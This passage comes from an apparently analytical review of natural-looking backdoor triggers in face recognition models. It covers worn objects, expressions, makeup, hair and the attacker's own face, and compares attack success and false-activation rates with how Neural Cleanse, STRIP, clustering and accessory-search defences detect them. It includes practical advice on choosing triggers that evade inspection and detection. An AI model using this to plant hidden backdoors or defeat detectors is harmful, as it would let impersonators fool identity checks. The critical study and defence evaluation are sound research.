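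The VSSC paper tested its trigger in face verification with a poisoning rate of 1%. One model learned generated green glasses as its trigger, and another learned generated bandanas. For comparison, a third model learned a photo of a real pair of green glasses, cut out and pasted onto faces. The paper calls this attack "Blended", although the trigger is a picture of an object rather than a pattern over the whole image. The paper's patch trigger was a small chessboard on the cheek.

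The researchers tested each trigger in up to three ways. They first added it to the image file, then printed images edited this way and photographed the prints with a phone, and finally photographed people wearing the real object. The last test was impossible for triggers with no physical counterpart. The table shows attack success rates.

| Trigger | Digital | Printed | Worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated bandana (VSSC) | 99.0% | 94.5% | 91.6% |
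| Generated green glasses (VSSC) | 91.1% | 84.0% | 80.5% |
| Pasted green glasses | 91.3% | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Chessboard patch | 84.8% | 58.1% | 68.8% |
| ISSBA | 89.1% | 78.2% | – |
| Reduced colours (BPP) | 77.7% | 69.1% | – |
| WaNet | 49.1% | 47.5% | – |
| SIG | 48.9% | 48.0% | – |

WaNet and SIG probably did not work at all, since both stayed near the apparent floor of 49% described earlier. If the same floor applies to worn objects, correcting for it gives rates of about 84% for the bandana, 62% for the green glasses after training on generated images, and 39% for the patch. The model trained on pasted glasses would respond to the real ones in only about 28% of cases. The order stays the same, but the gaps are much wider than in the uncorrected rates.

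The two rows for green glasses give the most direct evidence on how naturalness relates to effectiveness. The method that produces more natural-looking training images also produces the more effective trigger when people wear real glasses. Pasted and generated glasses succeeded equally often in digital images, but with real glasses the success rate was 80.5% for the model trained on generated images and 63.3% for the one trained on pasted images. This was despite the pasted glasses having the advantage of being a picture of the same pair that the participants wore.

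However, naturalness may not be the cause of that success. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the variety of the generated objects, which prepares the model for different angles and lighting. Crudely pasted glasses in many shapes and lighting conditions might work just as well, but the researchers did not try this on faces. They also did not ask anyone to judge the generated faces, because their human study used pictures of dogs.

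The evidence from worn objects is also thin, since it comes from 50 photographs with the trigger and 50 without. If the 50 photographs were independent trials for each model, the margin of error on the 17-point difference would be about 17 points. Repeated photographs of the same person increase the uncertainty, though testing both models on the same photographs would reduce it. The printed images show a similar advantage for generated glasses, 84.0% to 59.2%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

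Pasted objects had done much better in the experiment by Wenger and colleagues, where models trained on them responded well to the real objects. But those models only distinguished between ten people, whose faces were already in the training data, and the poisoning rates were far higher. The model that Wang and colleagues trained compared faces of people who were not in its training data. Pasted images may be good enough for a small closed-set system but not for open-set verification.

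Results outside face recognition suggest that everyday objects also need a high poisoning rate to work reliably as triggers. Wang and colleagues trained models on generated flowers, dog harnesses, nuts and strawberries, and tested them on 100 photographs of each real object. Success rates were 59–68% at a poisoning rate of 5%, and reached 81–100% only at 30%. A model apparently needs many examples to learn a whole category of objects as a trigger because, unlike a fixed patch, the objects vary in appearance.

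### When other people wear the same thing

In most of these attacks, the trigger works for anyone who wears it. An attacker can easily explain wearing an ordinary object in front of the camera, but because the object is ordinary, other people may wear it or something similar, and the system will then identify them as the target. A bright square on the cheek does not have this problem. Wenger and colleagues describe accidental activation as a weakness specific to physical triggers.

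Two experiments on faces measured how often it happens. Wenger and colleagues tested models with a sunglasses backdoor on the 26 accessories from their bandana test and on 15 other pairs of sunglasses. Dao and colleagues tested objects similar to the trigger on the accomplice, and the trigger itself on other people.

| Trigger in training | Object in the test | False activation |
|---|---|---|
| Bandana (Wenger) | 26 other accessories | over 50% for more than half of them |
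| Sunglasses (Wenger) | the same 26 accessories | 20% on average |
| Sunglasses (Wenger) | 15 other pairs of sunglasses | zero for 14 of them |
| Fake beard (Dao) | similar objects on the accomplice | 50.8% |
| Fake beard (Dao) | the trigger on other people | 12.5% |
| Sunglasses (Dao) | similar objects on the accomplice | 0.7% |
| Sunglasses (Dao) | the trigger on other people | 13.9% |

Sunglasses appear to be quite a specific trigger in both experiments, but Wenger and colleagues found that this depends on who else is in the training data. Three of their ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their ordinary photographs, so the model had learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target. When the researchers removed these three people and trained new models, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time, and the average rate for the 26 accessories rose above 50%.

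An attacker can therefore get very different results with the same sunglasses in two companies, depending on how many employees wear glasses. A low false activation rate in one dataset does not mean the rate will be low in another. Dao and colleagues also warn against using the false activation rates for similar objects to compare their triggers, because they chose those objects subjectively.

Both groups tried to reduce accidental activation. Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of people in five other bandanas, which lowered the rates for most accessories but did not eliminate accidental activation. Dao and colleagues adjusted their noise to make the backdoor respond less to other people. Activation by other people fell from 12.5% to 3.9% for the beard and from 13.9% to 2.5% for the sunglasses, and the accomplice's success rate did not fall. The rate for objects similar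 to the beard stayed at about 50%.

Ordinary objects can cause misidentification even without an attack. Dao and colleagues chose a target who wears black eyeglasses in most photographs and another volunteer who wears nothing on the face. A ResNet50 trained on clean data identified this volunteer as the target in 26% of photographs with sunglasses. After the researchers added just 12 correctly labelled photographs of the target in the same sunglasses, the rate rose to 75%. The attack was easy because the data already linked the target with black eyeglasses, which resemble the trigger. Reporting the 75% attack success rate without the 26% baseline would overstate the effect of the poisoning.

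The most natural images are unedited photographs that already contain the trigger object. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched public collections of object photographs for things that often appear together, such as jeans and a guitar, and changed only the labels. They left out triggers such as human hands and eyes, which are so common that they could set off the backdoor by accident. With three of the remaining triggers in one collection, the attack succeeded on an average of 68% of images, and benign accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. However, a category such as "jeans" or "chair" covers many different objects, and the success rate was well below that of a single pair of sunglasses on faces.

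Requiring a combination of objects can make a trigger more specific. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes an attack on software that locates objects in video, where the trigger is the relative position of two objects. Between 0.47% and 3.92% of frames with the objects in the wrong position still set off the backdoor. In the video with the most unusual results, the errors occurred when the positions were close to the required ones. These rates are much lower than those for bandanas, but they come from a different task and are weak evidence about combinations of accessories on a face.

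Wenger and colleagues advise choosing an object that is common enough not to attract attention but distinctive enough that few other people wear anything similar. Sunglasses in an unusual colour might meet both conditions. Generated triggers make the second condition harder to meet, because a model trained on green glasses in many shapes may respond to any green glasses. Wang and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because the attacker can use whatever pair is at hand, but they did not measure how often similar glasses activate the backdoor by accident.

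Even a moderate rate of accidental activation would soon be noticed in daily use. If 1,000 people pass a camera in a day, one in ten wears an accessory like those in the test, and 20% of these accessories set off the backdoor, the system would report the same wrong person 20 times a day. The operator would then have good reason to look for a backdoor, and Raj and colleagues have developed a method to identify which accessory is the trigger.

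## Can the face itself serve as the trigger?

If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, a guard can ask a traveller to take them off, and other people may happen to wear the same pair. Some researchers have therefore looked for triggers that add no object to the face, such as an expression, a change to the eyebrows, makeup or the attacker's own features. Sarkar and colleagues point out that people at border checks must remove hats and glasses and clear hair from their faces, but are usually given no instructions about their expressions.

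### Filters from a photo app

In their first experiment, Sarkar and colleagues used four FaceApp filters as triggers. They applied the filters by hand to photographs of ten celebrities from VGGFace2, with roughly 250 to 550 pictures of each, and trained a small network (ResNet-20) from scratch. They had in mind a dating site that sorts users by profile picture, where an attacker only has to upload an edited photograph.

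In this experiment, the filter is meant to act as a trigger on only one person's face. The model learns to identify that person as the target when the filter appears, so the attack success rate describes a single attacker, not everyone except the target. Benign accuracy is in brackets.

| Filter | 10% poisoning | 15% poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 81.8% (91.5%) | 89.5% (90.5%) |
| Old age | 70.0% (93.9%) | 85.0% (90.4%) |
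| Young age | 66.7% (93.8%) | 94.7% (93.4%) |
| Makeup | 58.3% (93.0%) | 68.4% (93.4%) |

Sarkar and colleagues aimed for a benign accuracy above 90% and kept the best model from each training run. They don't list a clean model's accuracy, so the table doesn't show how much the backdoor lowered accuracy.

The success rates seem to come from very few images. At the higher poisoning rate, 94.7% is 18 out of 19, 89.5% is 17 out of 19, 68.4% is 13 out of 19 and 85% is 17 out of 20. The figures in the other column fit tests with 10 to 12 images. The plausible range is about 74–100% for 18 successes out of 19 and about 43–87% for 13 out of 19. These ranges overlap, so the experiment can't reliably rank even the best and worst filters.

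The makeup filter did come last at both poisoning rates, and the smile filter did well at both. Sarkar and colleagues chose a smile that shows the teeth because the extra white area makes a stronger trigger. The amount of change doesn't explain the order, since the smile filter alters slightly less of the image than the makeup filter.

### Real expressions

For the second experiment, Sarkar and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, because its images are labelled with both the person's name and the expression. They tested four expressions. This time the trigger was supposed to work for everyone. The clean training images showed people without the expression, and the poisoned ones showed various people with it, all labelled with the target's name. The network was an Inception-v3 pretrained on other images.

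| Expression | Lower poisoning rate | Higher poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 70% (94%) | 90% (94%) |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% (87%) | 70% (86%) |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% (96%) | 60% (94%) |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% (96%) | 80% (96%) |

Sarkar and colleagues report poisoning rates of 33% and 50%, which seem to be shares of the photographs under the target's name rather than of the whole training set. They had 20 to 22 clean training photographs of each person and 20 poisoned images. The poisoned images were therefore about half of the photographs under the target's name, but only about 9% of all training photographs for ten people. On this reading, the 33% rate corresponds to ten poisoned images, or about 5% of the total.

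Each success rate comes from ten photographs and each benign accuracy from 50. The apparent decline for narrowed eyes is a difference of one photograph. Nine successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 55% to nearly 100%. The ten photographs include one of each person, so one probably shows the target, and correctly identifying the target in that photograph would count as a successful attack.

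The celebrities were smiling or raising their eyebrows for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and annotators labelled the pictures later. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an attacker can produce a suitable expression on demand in front of a camera.

A real smile differs from face to face, which makes it a sample-specific trigger. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* that such triggers are harder to learn than fixed patterns. They turned two sample-specific triggers, WaNet and ISSBA, into fixed patterns and trained models on photographs of objects and animals. The fixed versions always succeeded more often, by over 30 percentage points when the poisoning rate was around 1%. This may be one reason no expression succeeded on more than 70% of photographs when only ten images were poisoned.

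### Two verdicts on FaceHack

Sarkar and colleagues conclude that their triggers achieve high success rates, but Sun and colleagues write that FaceHack "fails to achieve significant attack effectiveness". They disagree partly about what success rate counts as effective. Seven of the 16 results in the two tables fail by the 70% cut-off that Sun and colleagues use. At a poisoning rate of 10%, which Sun and colleagues use throughout, only the smile filter is clearly above the cut-off.

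The makeup filter's 58% is hard to compare with the 96% that Sun and colleagues report for their own makeup trigger, because the two tests differ in the people, the networks and the number of people who can use the trigger. Sun and colleagues did not run the FaceHack filters on their own data. They also cite a journal version of FaceHack that Sarkar and colleagues published in 2022 with two additional authors, so their verdict may refer to other results. The 2020 experiments show that a model can learn these triggers, but they are too small to show whether any of the triggers is reliable.

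### Can a smile work without constant misfires?

The success rate for expressions also measures accidental activation. If the model identifies 90% of smiling people as the target, it does so whether or not they are attackers. The benign accuracy of 94% doesn't reflect these errors, because Sarkar and colleagues kept photographs with the trigger expression out of the clean test images. If 1,000 travellers pass a camera in a day and 5% of them smile, a model with this backdoor would misidentify about 45 of them as the target.

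An attacker could avoid the problem by choosing a system in which hardly anyone smiles, such as one that uses passport photographs, which generally have to show a neutral expression. Smiling is ordinary in everyday life, but it would work as a trigger there because it is rare in that dataset. That rarity would also make 20 smiling pictures under one name easy to spot.

The attacker could also make the trigger work for only one person, as in the experiment with filters. Other people's smiles would then not activate the backdoor, but the model would have to learn a combination of a face and an expression. Sarkar and colleagues did not test this with real expressions.

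Another option is an extreme expression. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* tested this on forgery detection, which is easier than recognising people because there are only two answers (real or fake) and tens of thousands of training images for each. The researchers measured smiles by the share of the face that the mouth takes up. This share was below 2.5% in most ordinary pictures, and they generated smiling faces that exceeded it.

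With a poisoning rate of 2.78%, a moderate smile triggered the backdoor on 86.3% of images and a broader one on 97.7%. The researchers attribute the difference to the many ordinary generated faces that also have a moderate smile. Making the face look younger as well raised the moderate smile's success rate to 95.1%, because fewer ordinary faces have both features.

The researchers also had to add generated faces without the trigger, correctly labelled as fake. Otherwise the model tended to accept all the attacker's generated faces as real, whatever their expression. Wenger and colleagues used a similar remedy for their bandana trigger.

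These results don't carry over directly to a person at a camera. An attacker can smile very broadly, but holding that smile while walking through a border gate would look odd, and an attacker can't become younger. Exaggerating a common expression or combining it with something else can make it a usable trigger, but also makes it less ordinary, which was part of its appeal.

### Marks in the eyebrows or beard

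A mark hidden in facial hair changes the face much less. In *Backdoors hidden in facial features*, Xue, He and colleagues (2021) put the trigger inside masks shaped like eyebrows and beards. In a second version, AI software blends the trigger into the face to make it look more natural. Xue and colleagues argue that glasses and bandanas are conspicuous and that strict identity checks don't allow them.

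The attack reached a success rate of up to 100% on two face recognition networks, DeepID1 and VGGFace, and reduced benign accuracy by as little as 0.01% and 0.02%. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Embedding Backdoors as the Facial Features* (2020), reports matching figures for DeepID1. These are all best cases, and the highest success rate and the smallest loss of accuracy may have come from different triggers.

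Naturalness is again judged by comparing the image with the clean original. In the best case, the trigger changed only 0.16% of the pixels. But the white square that Sun and colleagues used as a conspicuous baseline covers 0.13% of the picture, so a small pixel change doesn't show that an eyebrow trigger looks natural. A better argument for eyebrows is their position. Wenger and colleagues found that triggers work best near the middle of the face, and eyebrows are among the few places there where a small dark shape is normal. Similarly, the fake beard was among the most effective objects Dao and colleagues tested.

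### Hair colour and other attributes

Zhu and colleagues use a larger feature of the person as the trigger. They call it an attribute, meaning a property people would mention when describing a picture. For faces, they chose a tall "hi-top" haircut dyed purple, which an image editor adds to each photograph. They argue that people and models both treat faint patterns as noise, so these patterns must stay weak to go unnoticed. A haircut can change a large part of the image and still look like part of the person.

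They tested it as a clean-label attack on 20 people from VGGFace2, with 400 training photographs of each. The editor turned the hair purple in 320 of the target's 400 photographs, or 4% of the whole training set, and every photograph kept its correct name. The attack succeeded on 78.2% of test images with one network and 80.6% with another. Benign accuracy fell from 80.2% to 79.7% with the first network and from 78.6% to 77.2% with the second.

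These are good results for a clean-label attack. WaNet, which warps images slightly, succeeded on 14.5% and 9.9% of images when it also used correct labels, and the best of the other clean-label attacks succeeded on 46.4% and 55.9%. The attack also worked with several triggers and targets, with success rates from 74% to 87% across four combinations of haircut and colour, and from 78% to 89% across four targets.

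Zhu and colleagues recommend that the attacker choose "rare values but not abnormal" for the attribute used as the trigger. If a value is common in the dataset, the model learns from other people's correctly labelled photographs that it doesn't indicate the target. Purple hair is rarer than a smile, but whether it is abnormal depends on the place, and Zhu and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the pictures.

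Zhu and colleagues assume that the people who use the dataset don't know what the target looks like, which is a strong assumption for a company that trains a model on its own employees. Each edited picture may look plausible on its own, but even a stranger might wonder why someone has the same purple haircut in four photographs out of five and a different one in the rest. To use the trigger in front of a camera, an attacker would need dye or a wig, but they tested only edited images.

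### How MakeupAttack balances realism and effect

Makeup is more common than purple hair and can cover much of the face. Sun and colleagues trained a generator that takes the makeup from one photograph and applies it to the face in another. In simplified form, the training reduces a sum of penalties:

$$L = \underbrace{L_{\text{authentic}} + L_{\text{makeup}} + L_{\text{restore}} + L_{\text{change}}}_{\text{keep the image realistic}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{(1-\cos\theta)}_{\text{pull towards the target}}$$

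The first penalty rises when two further networks correctly distinguish generated pictures from real photographs. The second compares the colours of the lips, skin and eye area with those in the makeup photograph. The third checks that removing the makeup gives back the original face, which helps keep the generator from altering the person's features. The fourth uses pixel differences and LPIPS to limit unnecessary changes.

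The last penalty concerns the face recognition model under attack. Here θ is the angle between the features this model extracts from the made-up face and from a real photograph of the target. The penalty is 1 when the two sets of features are unrelated (90 degrees) and about 0.13 at 30 degrees. Reducing it brings the image's features closer to the target's, even if a person sees no resemblance.

The weight λ plays a similar role to the blend ratio used by Chen and colleagues, with higher values favouring effectiveness over realism. Sun and colleagues did not report success rates for different weights, so it is unknown how much effectiveness their attack loses when it is made more natural.

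### What retraining the generator adds

Sun and colleagues first trained the generator without the last penalty, so its images had makeup but nothing designed to point to the target. Halfway through training the face recognition model, they retrained the generator with that penalty and replaced the poisoned images with new ones. The table compares both versions with the white patch. Results are averaged over three networks, with benign accuracy in brackets.

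| Trigger | PubFig | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – (89.0%) | – (98.7%) |
| Makeup, generator not retrained | 95.4% (85.1%) | 99.7% (98.1%) |
| Makeup, generator retrained | 96.0% (89.4%) | 99.8% (98.4%) |
| White patch | 100% (87.0%) | 99.6% (98.3%) |

On VGGFace2, the makeup is as effective as the patch. On PubFig it is four points behind, mainly because it succeeds on only 92.5% of images with VGG-16. Makeup is therefore almost as effective as the much more noticeable patch, at least in edited images.

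Retraining the generator hardly affects the success rate. The accuracy figures on PubFig are consistent with a test set of 434 photographs, seven of each person. At that size, the gains on the three networks amount to between two and four photographs. On VGGFace2, both versions are so close to 100% that almost no improvement is possible.

Benign accuracy improved more, by about four points on PubFig. Sun and colleagues report a maximum gain of 1.85 points in their text, but their table shows 5.5 points for two of the networks. But one of the backdoored models is also 1.6 points more accurate than the clean model. Poisoning shouldn't make a model better at recognising people, so part of the improvement may be a chance difference between training runs.

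They also say that retraining makes the images more natural, with fainter makeup and fewer visible flaws, but their only evidence is the example pictures. They could at least have used LPIPS to check whether the images made after retraining were closer to the originals. If the makeup did become fainter without becoming less effective, the attack improved on invisibility, but ratings from people would still be needed to show whether the faces also looked more ordinary.

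The extra penalty also makes the success rate harder to interpret. It can make a face resemble the target to the model, as an adversarial example does, so some of the images might also fool a clean model. Sun and colleagues don't report how often that happens. The version without retraining doesn't have this problem and still reaches 95.4%, so it is stronger evidence that makeup itself can work as a trigger.

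That version is also a more realistic attack. Sun and colleagues say their method needs only poisoned data and queries to the model. However, retraining uses features from inside a half-trained model, and the attacker has to swap the poisoned images during training. Someone who only contributes photographs to a dataset could not access those features or swap the images.

### Where makeup looks ordinary

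*From Detection to Correction* uses MakeupAttack as its example of a trigger that doesn't look suspicious. Whether makeup looks suspicious depends heavily on who is in the picture and where it was taken. PubFig and VGGFace2 consist of pictures of public figures, many of whom wear professional makeup at events and on television, so eyeshadow and lipstick attract little attention there. The same makeup might stand out in staff photographs from a building site, or on a man in many workplaces.

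For men, too, Sun and colleagues rely on their example pictures. They acknowledge that makeup software often works better on women, because women are more common in its training data. They say their generator avoids this bias. A test would have to compare ratings for men and women, with and without makeup. Participants would also need to know whether the pictures were passport photographs or came from a film premiere.

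A changed face is also harder to pass off as natural to someone who knows the person. Makeup on a colleague who has never worn it may look unremarkable to a stranger but very strange to the receptionist. Purple hair and an artificially aged face have the same problem, as do glasses to a lesser degree, since people often change them.

The backdoored models recognise people in clean photographs about as well as the clean models do, even though some of those photographs must contain real makeup. The models therefore don't seem to respond to makeup in general, or they would misfire more often. They may respond to particular styles, since Sun and colleagues used 16 makeup photographs in training and only the most frequently chosen one in the test. They may also have learned slight traces that the generator leaves in all its images.

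This matters for an attack at a camera because real lipstick and eyeshadow can copy a makeup style but not the traces of a generator. All of the reported successes come from digital makeup, so they don't show whether a person could set off the backdoor by wearing real cosmetics. Tests on photographs of volunteers in real makeup would answer this, as the tests with worn sunglasses did for glasses.

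### The attacker's own face as a master key

The last kind of trigger is the attacker's own unaltered face. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* describes a model that compares two faces and always reports a match when one of them is the attacker's. The attacker can pass as any enrolled user without choosing a victim in advance.

The researchers used their own faces as triggers and photographed themselves with different cameras and in different poses. They report high success rates even at a poisoning rate of 1%. Their experiment goes further than Chen and colleagues' test with noisy copies of a single photograph, because the model has to recognise the attacker in new pictures. But the researchers assume that the attacker controls the whole training process, whereas Chen and colleagues only added images to the data.

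A face used as a trigger looks natural because the photograph is unaltered. There is no clean version to compare it with, so PSNR, SSIM and image hashes can't be applied, and participants asked to find the altered picture could only guess. The attacker also needs no accessory that a guard could ask them to remove. Accidental activation should be rare, since only people whom the model confuses with the attacker would set off the backdoor.

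To learn the backdoor, the model needs training pairs that label the attacker and somebody else as the same person, and anyone who looked at such a pair would see that the label is wrong. In this scenario the attacker trains the model, so nobody else needs to see the pairs. If the data came from outside, an inspector could still find the wrong labels by comparing faces with names, however natural the trigger looked.

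A similar limit applies at the camera, where a natural trigger hides the means of the deception from an observer but doesn't hide the false identity from someone who checks it. An officer who compares the traveller with the passport photograph sees two different people, however ordinary the traveller looks. This is true of every trigger in an impersonation attack, but it is especially clear with the master key because nothing else in the picture could look wrong.

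The attack may also depend on the type of model. Le Roux and colleagues group it with master face attacks and note that it worked on Siamese networks, which process two faces in parallel and compare them. A network that scores pairs directly can learn to output "match" whenever one of the faces is the attacker's. A system that compares embeddings by their cosine is more constrained, because one embedding can't be close to many others that point in different directions.

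This limit can be strict. Suppose the embeddings of all enrolled people have a similarity of 0 to one another. The squared similarities between the attacker's embedding and theirs then add up to at most 1. With a threshold of 0.36, each match adds at least 0.36², or about 0.13, to that sum, so the attacker can match at most seven people, however many have enrolled. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, and a backdoor might move them, but the calculation fits the low success rates that Le Roux and colleagues found when only one of the two faces carried the trigger. However, they used added patterns and did not test an unaltered face.

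## Does a natural-looking trigger also escape technical defences?

An operator who keeps getting the same wrong name may suspect a backdoor, but a developer would want to find it before the system goes into use. The common detection programs examine how the model reacts to images, not whether the images look ordinary, so they may detect a trigger that no person notices and miss a garish one.

### What the common defences search for

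Neural Cleanse tests a finished model. For each person t whom the model knows, it computes the smallest change that makes the model report t on every image. The change consists of a pattern p and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\,x + m\,p,\; t\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term falls as the model assigns more images to t, and the second grows with the size of the mask. If a small patch sets off the backdoor, the target identity should need a much smaller mask than any other identity. Neural Cleanse measures how far each mask's size is from the median, in units of the typical deviation, and treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose the median is 100 pixels and the typical deviation is 20. An identity with a 40-pixel mask scores 3, which exposes the backdoor.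 If the trigger is a hat and the target's mask is 80 pixels, the score is 1 and the model passes.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures examine the training images instead. Both record the activations (neuron outputs) that the images labelled with one name produce in a late layer of the model. The model recognises the poisoned images by the trigger and the genuine ones by the face, so their activations should differ. Activation Clustering sorts the images into two groups by their activations. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the images that lie furthest along it.

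STRIP works while the system is in use. It mixes each incoming image with many random clean ones and records the model's answers. Mixtures of ordinary faces confuse the model, so its answers vary, but if a trigger survives the mixing, the model keeps naming the target. STRIP measures the variation by the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i$$

where a_i is the probability that the model gives to person i. With ten people, H is 3.3 bits if all are equally likely and about 0.1 bits if the model gives the target 99%. STRIP flags images with low average entropy, and the operator sets the threshold by choosing a tolerable share of false alarms.

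### Real objects against four defences

Wenger and colleagues ran these defences on models backdoored with six of their seven trigger objects, leaving out the earrings. The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected. For the other three defences, it shows the share of poisoned images, or images with the trigger, that they detected.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
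|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |

Wenger and colleagues conclude that all four defences fail, but STRIP fails only partly. It flagged 41% of images with sunglasses at a setting that flags 5% of ordinary images. If three attempts were independent, an attacker in sunglasses would have about a 79% chance of being flagged at least once. Wenger and colleagues attribute the misses to STRIP's mixing of images, which fades real objects more than bright digital patterns.

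The high poisoning rate may have caused two of the other defences to fail. At a rate of 25%, about three quarters of the photographs under the target's name were poisoned. Activation Clustering, in its usual form, and Spectral Signatures both look for a minority of unusual images, but here the genuine photographs were the minority. This would help explain why Activation Clustering flagged 58–74% of clean images, a larger share than it flagged of poisoned ones. It would also fit the fact that Spectral Signatures gave nearly identical results for all six objects.

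When the researchers removed the images that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. Even if the method had removed only poisoned images, the remaining poisoned images would have made up about 16% of the data, which is within the range the researchers had found sufficient for an attack. They did not test the defences against a digital patch in the same ten-person setting, so the table doesn't show how much of the result is due to the real objects and how much to the setting.

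They suggest that real objects may already lie within the features that the model uses for clean images. As evidence, they report correlations between the activations of clean images and those of images with each object. In the last fully connected layer, the correlation is 0.33 for sunglasses, 0.48 for the bandana and between 0.68 and 0.74 for the dots, tape and tattoos. If familiarity kept the activations normal, sunglasses should have one of the highest values because they are common on faces, but they have the lowest. The figures also seem to come from a single model with a sunglasses backdoor. A tattoo is not the trigger in that model, so there is little reason to expect it to change the activations much.

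### Filters, expressions and makeup

Sarkar and colleagues tested their four photo filters and four real expressions against a larger set of defences. They conclude that the triggers circumvent all of them, but their results are more mixed. Spectral Signatures clearly separated the poisoned images for the slightly open mouth. Activation Clustering detected 60% of the images with that trigger and 68% of those with the smile filter, but at most 10% for each of the other six. STRIP, set to flag 1% of clean images, missed every filter and the real smile, and caught two or three of the ten test photographs for each of the other expressions.

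Neural Cleanse named the wrong target for seven of the eight models. With ten people to choose from, guessing would do about as well. It missed the filters because the attack was designed so that each one worked as a trigger on only one person's face, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for a change that works on everyone. A white square that worked on only one person would be protected in the same way.

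In another test, Sarkar and colleagues retrained the models on images with added noise, the first stage of a defence called NNoculation. For narrowed eyes, the success rate fell from at least 60% to 20%, while benign accuracy stayed between 92% and 95%. They count this as a failure of the defence, which is supposed to bring the rate below 10%. But 20% is two photographs out of ten, and one of the ten probably shows the target. The real smile remained more effective, with a success rate of 70–90% after retraining. For the filters, retraining also greatly reduced benign accuracy.

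Sun and colleagues present most of their defence results for makeup as plots. Clean and poisoned images overlap in the plots for both STRIP and Spectral Signatures, but the researchers give no detection rates. Their test of Spectral Signatures has the weakness described above, because poisoned images outnumbered genuine ones under the target's name by at least six to one.

The paper reports a Neural Cleanse mask size for the target of below 40 pixels with the white patch and above 160 with makeup, but it gives no sizes for other people. The defence looks for a mask that is unusually small compared with other people's, so these figures don't show whether the makeup model would pass. A mask of 160 pixels covers only 0.3% of the picture and could still be unusually small.

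Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to serve the backdoor. One pruning method, CLP, stopped the makeup attack but also severely damaged ordinary recognition. Sun and colleagues count this as the attack successfully resisting the defence, although a developer would at least not deploy the damaged model. Their paper does not report how CLP affects a clean model, so the damage may come from the pruning method rather than from the makeup.

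### Size and variety matter more than looks

Besides looking more natural than a small patch, many of these triggers are large or take a different form on each face. Either property can defeat the defences, whether or not the trigger looks natural. For example, a cartoon blended over the whole picture is obvious to anyone, but it is as unlike a small patch as an old-age filter is.

Sun and colleagues used 16 makeup styles in the poisoned images to scatter the images' activations. With a single style, the poisoned images grouped more distinctly in the researchers' plots. Using more styles does not make any one face look more natural, so the variety accounts for the difference. Similarly, the noise mode of Nguyen and Tran's warping attack hid the backdoor from detection software without changing how the trigger looked.

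The table of worn objects also gives little support for a direct link between naturalness and escaping detection. Neural Cleanse missed all the models backdoored with facial tattoos, which few people wear, but found one in ten of those backdoored with sunglasses. *FIDA* (2026), which describes an attack using features such as eyebrow shape and makeup, argues that such triggers resemble ordinary variation between faces, but says only that they "may" be less compatible with existing defences.

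### Searching a library of accessories

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) treats worn objects as a special case of semantic triggers, which are meaningful features of a scene, and notes that semantic triggers have been studied less. However, defences are starting to drop the assumption that a trigger is a small patch. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) proposes a way to detect and remove diverse triggers without access to the model's internals.

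Raj and colleagues built a defence for worn objects. It first computes a rough pattern that shifts the model's predictions on clean images towards one person, much as Neural Cleanse does, but with an extra penalty that favours smooth patches of colour over scattered dots. The result doesn't look like a real object. The defence then compares it with a library of 50 pictures of sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and fake moustaches. For each accessory, it finds the size and position that best match the pattern, pastes the accessory onto clean faces at that size and position, and counts how often the model identifies them as that person.

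The researchers tested the method on 50 networks trained to recognise 1,283 people, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The library held similar accessories, such as another model of red sunglasses, but not the same ones. In 74% of the networks, one of the five highest-ranked accessories matched the trigger in type and colour. A brute-force search, which pastes every accessory at many positions and sizes, found a match in 56%. That is a difference of only nine networks, but the gap widened when the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the library, with the method succeeding in 68% and the brute-force search in 38%.

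Identifying the trigger is useful only if the developer knows there is one. In a separate test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, Raj and colleagues flagged a network if any accessory made it identify more than a threshold share of images as the same person. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.817, meaning a random backdoored network scored higher than a random clean one about 82% of the time. With the threshold at 80% of images, the method detected 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones.

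The 94% detection rate is an average over ten repetitions, each using ten backdoored networks drawn at random from the pool of 50. The researchers describe only ten clean networks, so the repetitions probably added no information about false alarms. Five false alarms among ten clean networks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. At the reported rates, if one network in 100 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the flagged networks would have one.

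Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as backdoors that nobody planted. Dao and colleagues found a milder example, a clean model that confused a volunteer in sunglasses with someone who usually wears glasses. The size of the search also makes false alarms likely. Pairing 50 accessories with 1,283 people gives about 64,000 combinations, and one above the threshold is enough to flag the network.

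Planted backdoors also respond to accessories that the attacker never used. The top-ranked accessory worked on more than 80% of images in 46 of the 50 networks, but the type and colour the attacker used ranked in the top five in only 37. So in at least nine networks, the search found a different accessory that worked. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a related result for patterns computed separately for each image. Because many changes besides the original trigger can activate a backdoor, a defender can detect it without recovering the exact trigger. But retraining a model to ignore the known trigger, such as red sunglasses, leaves the others working.

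### Vision-language models and corrective noise

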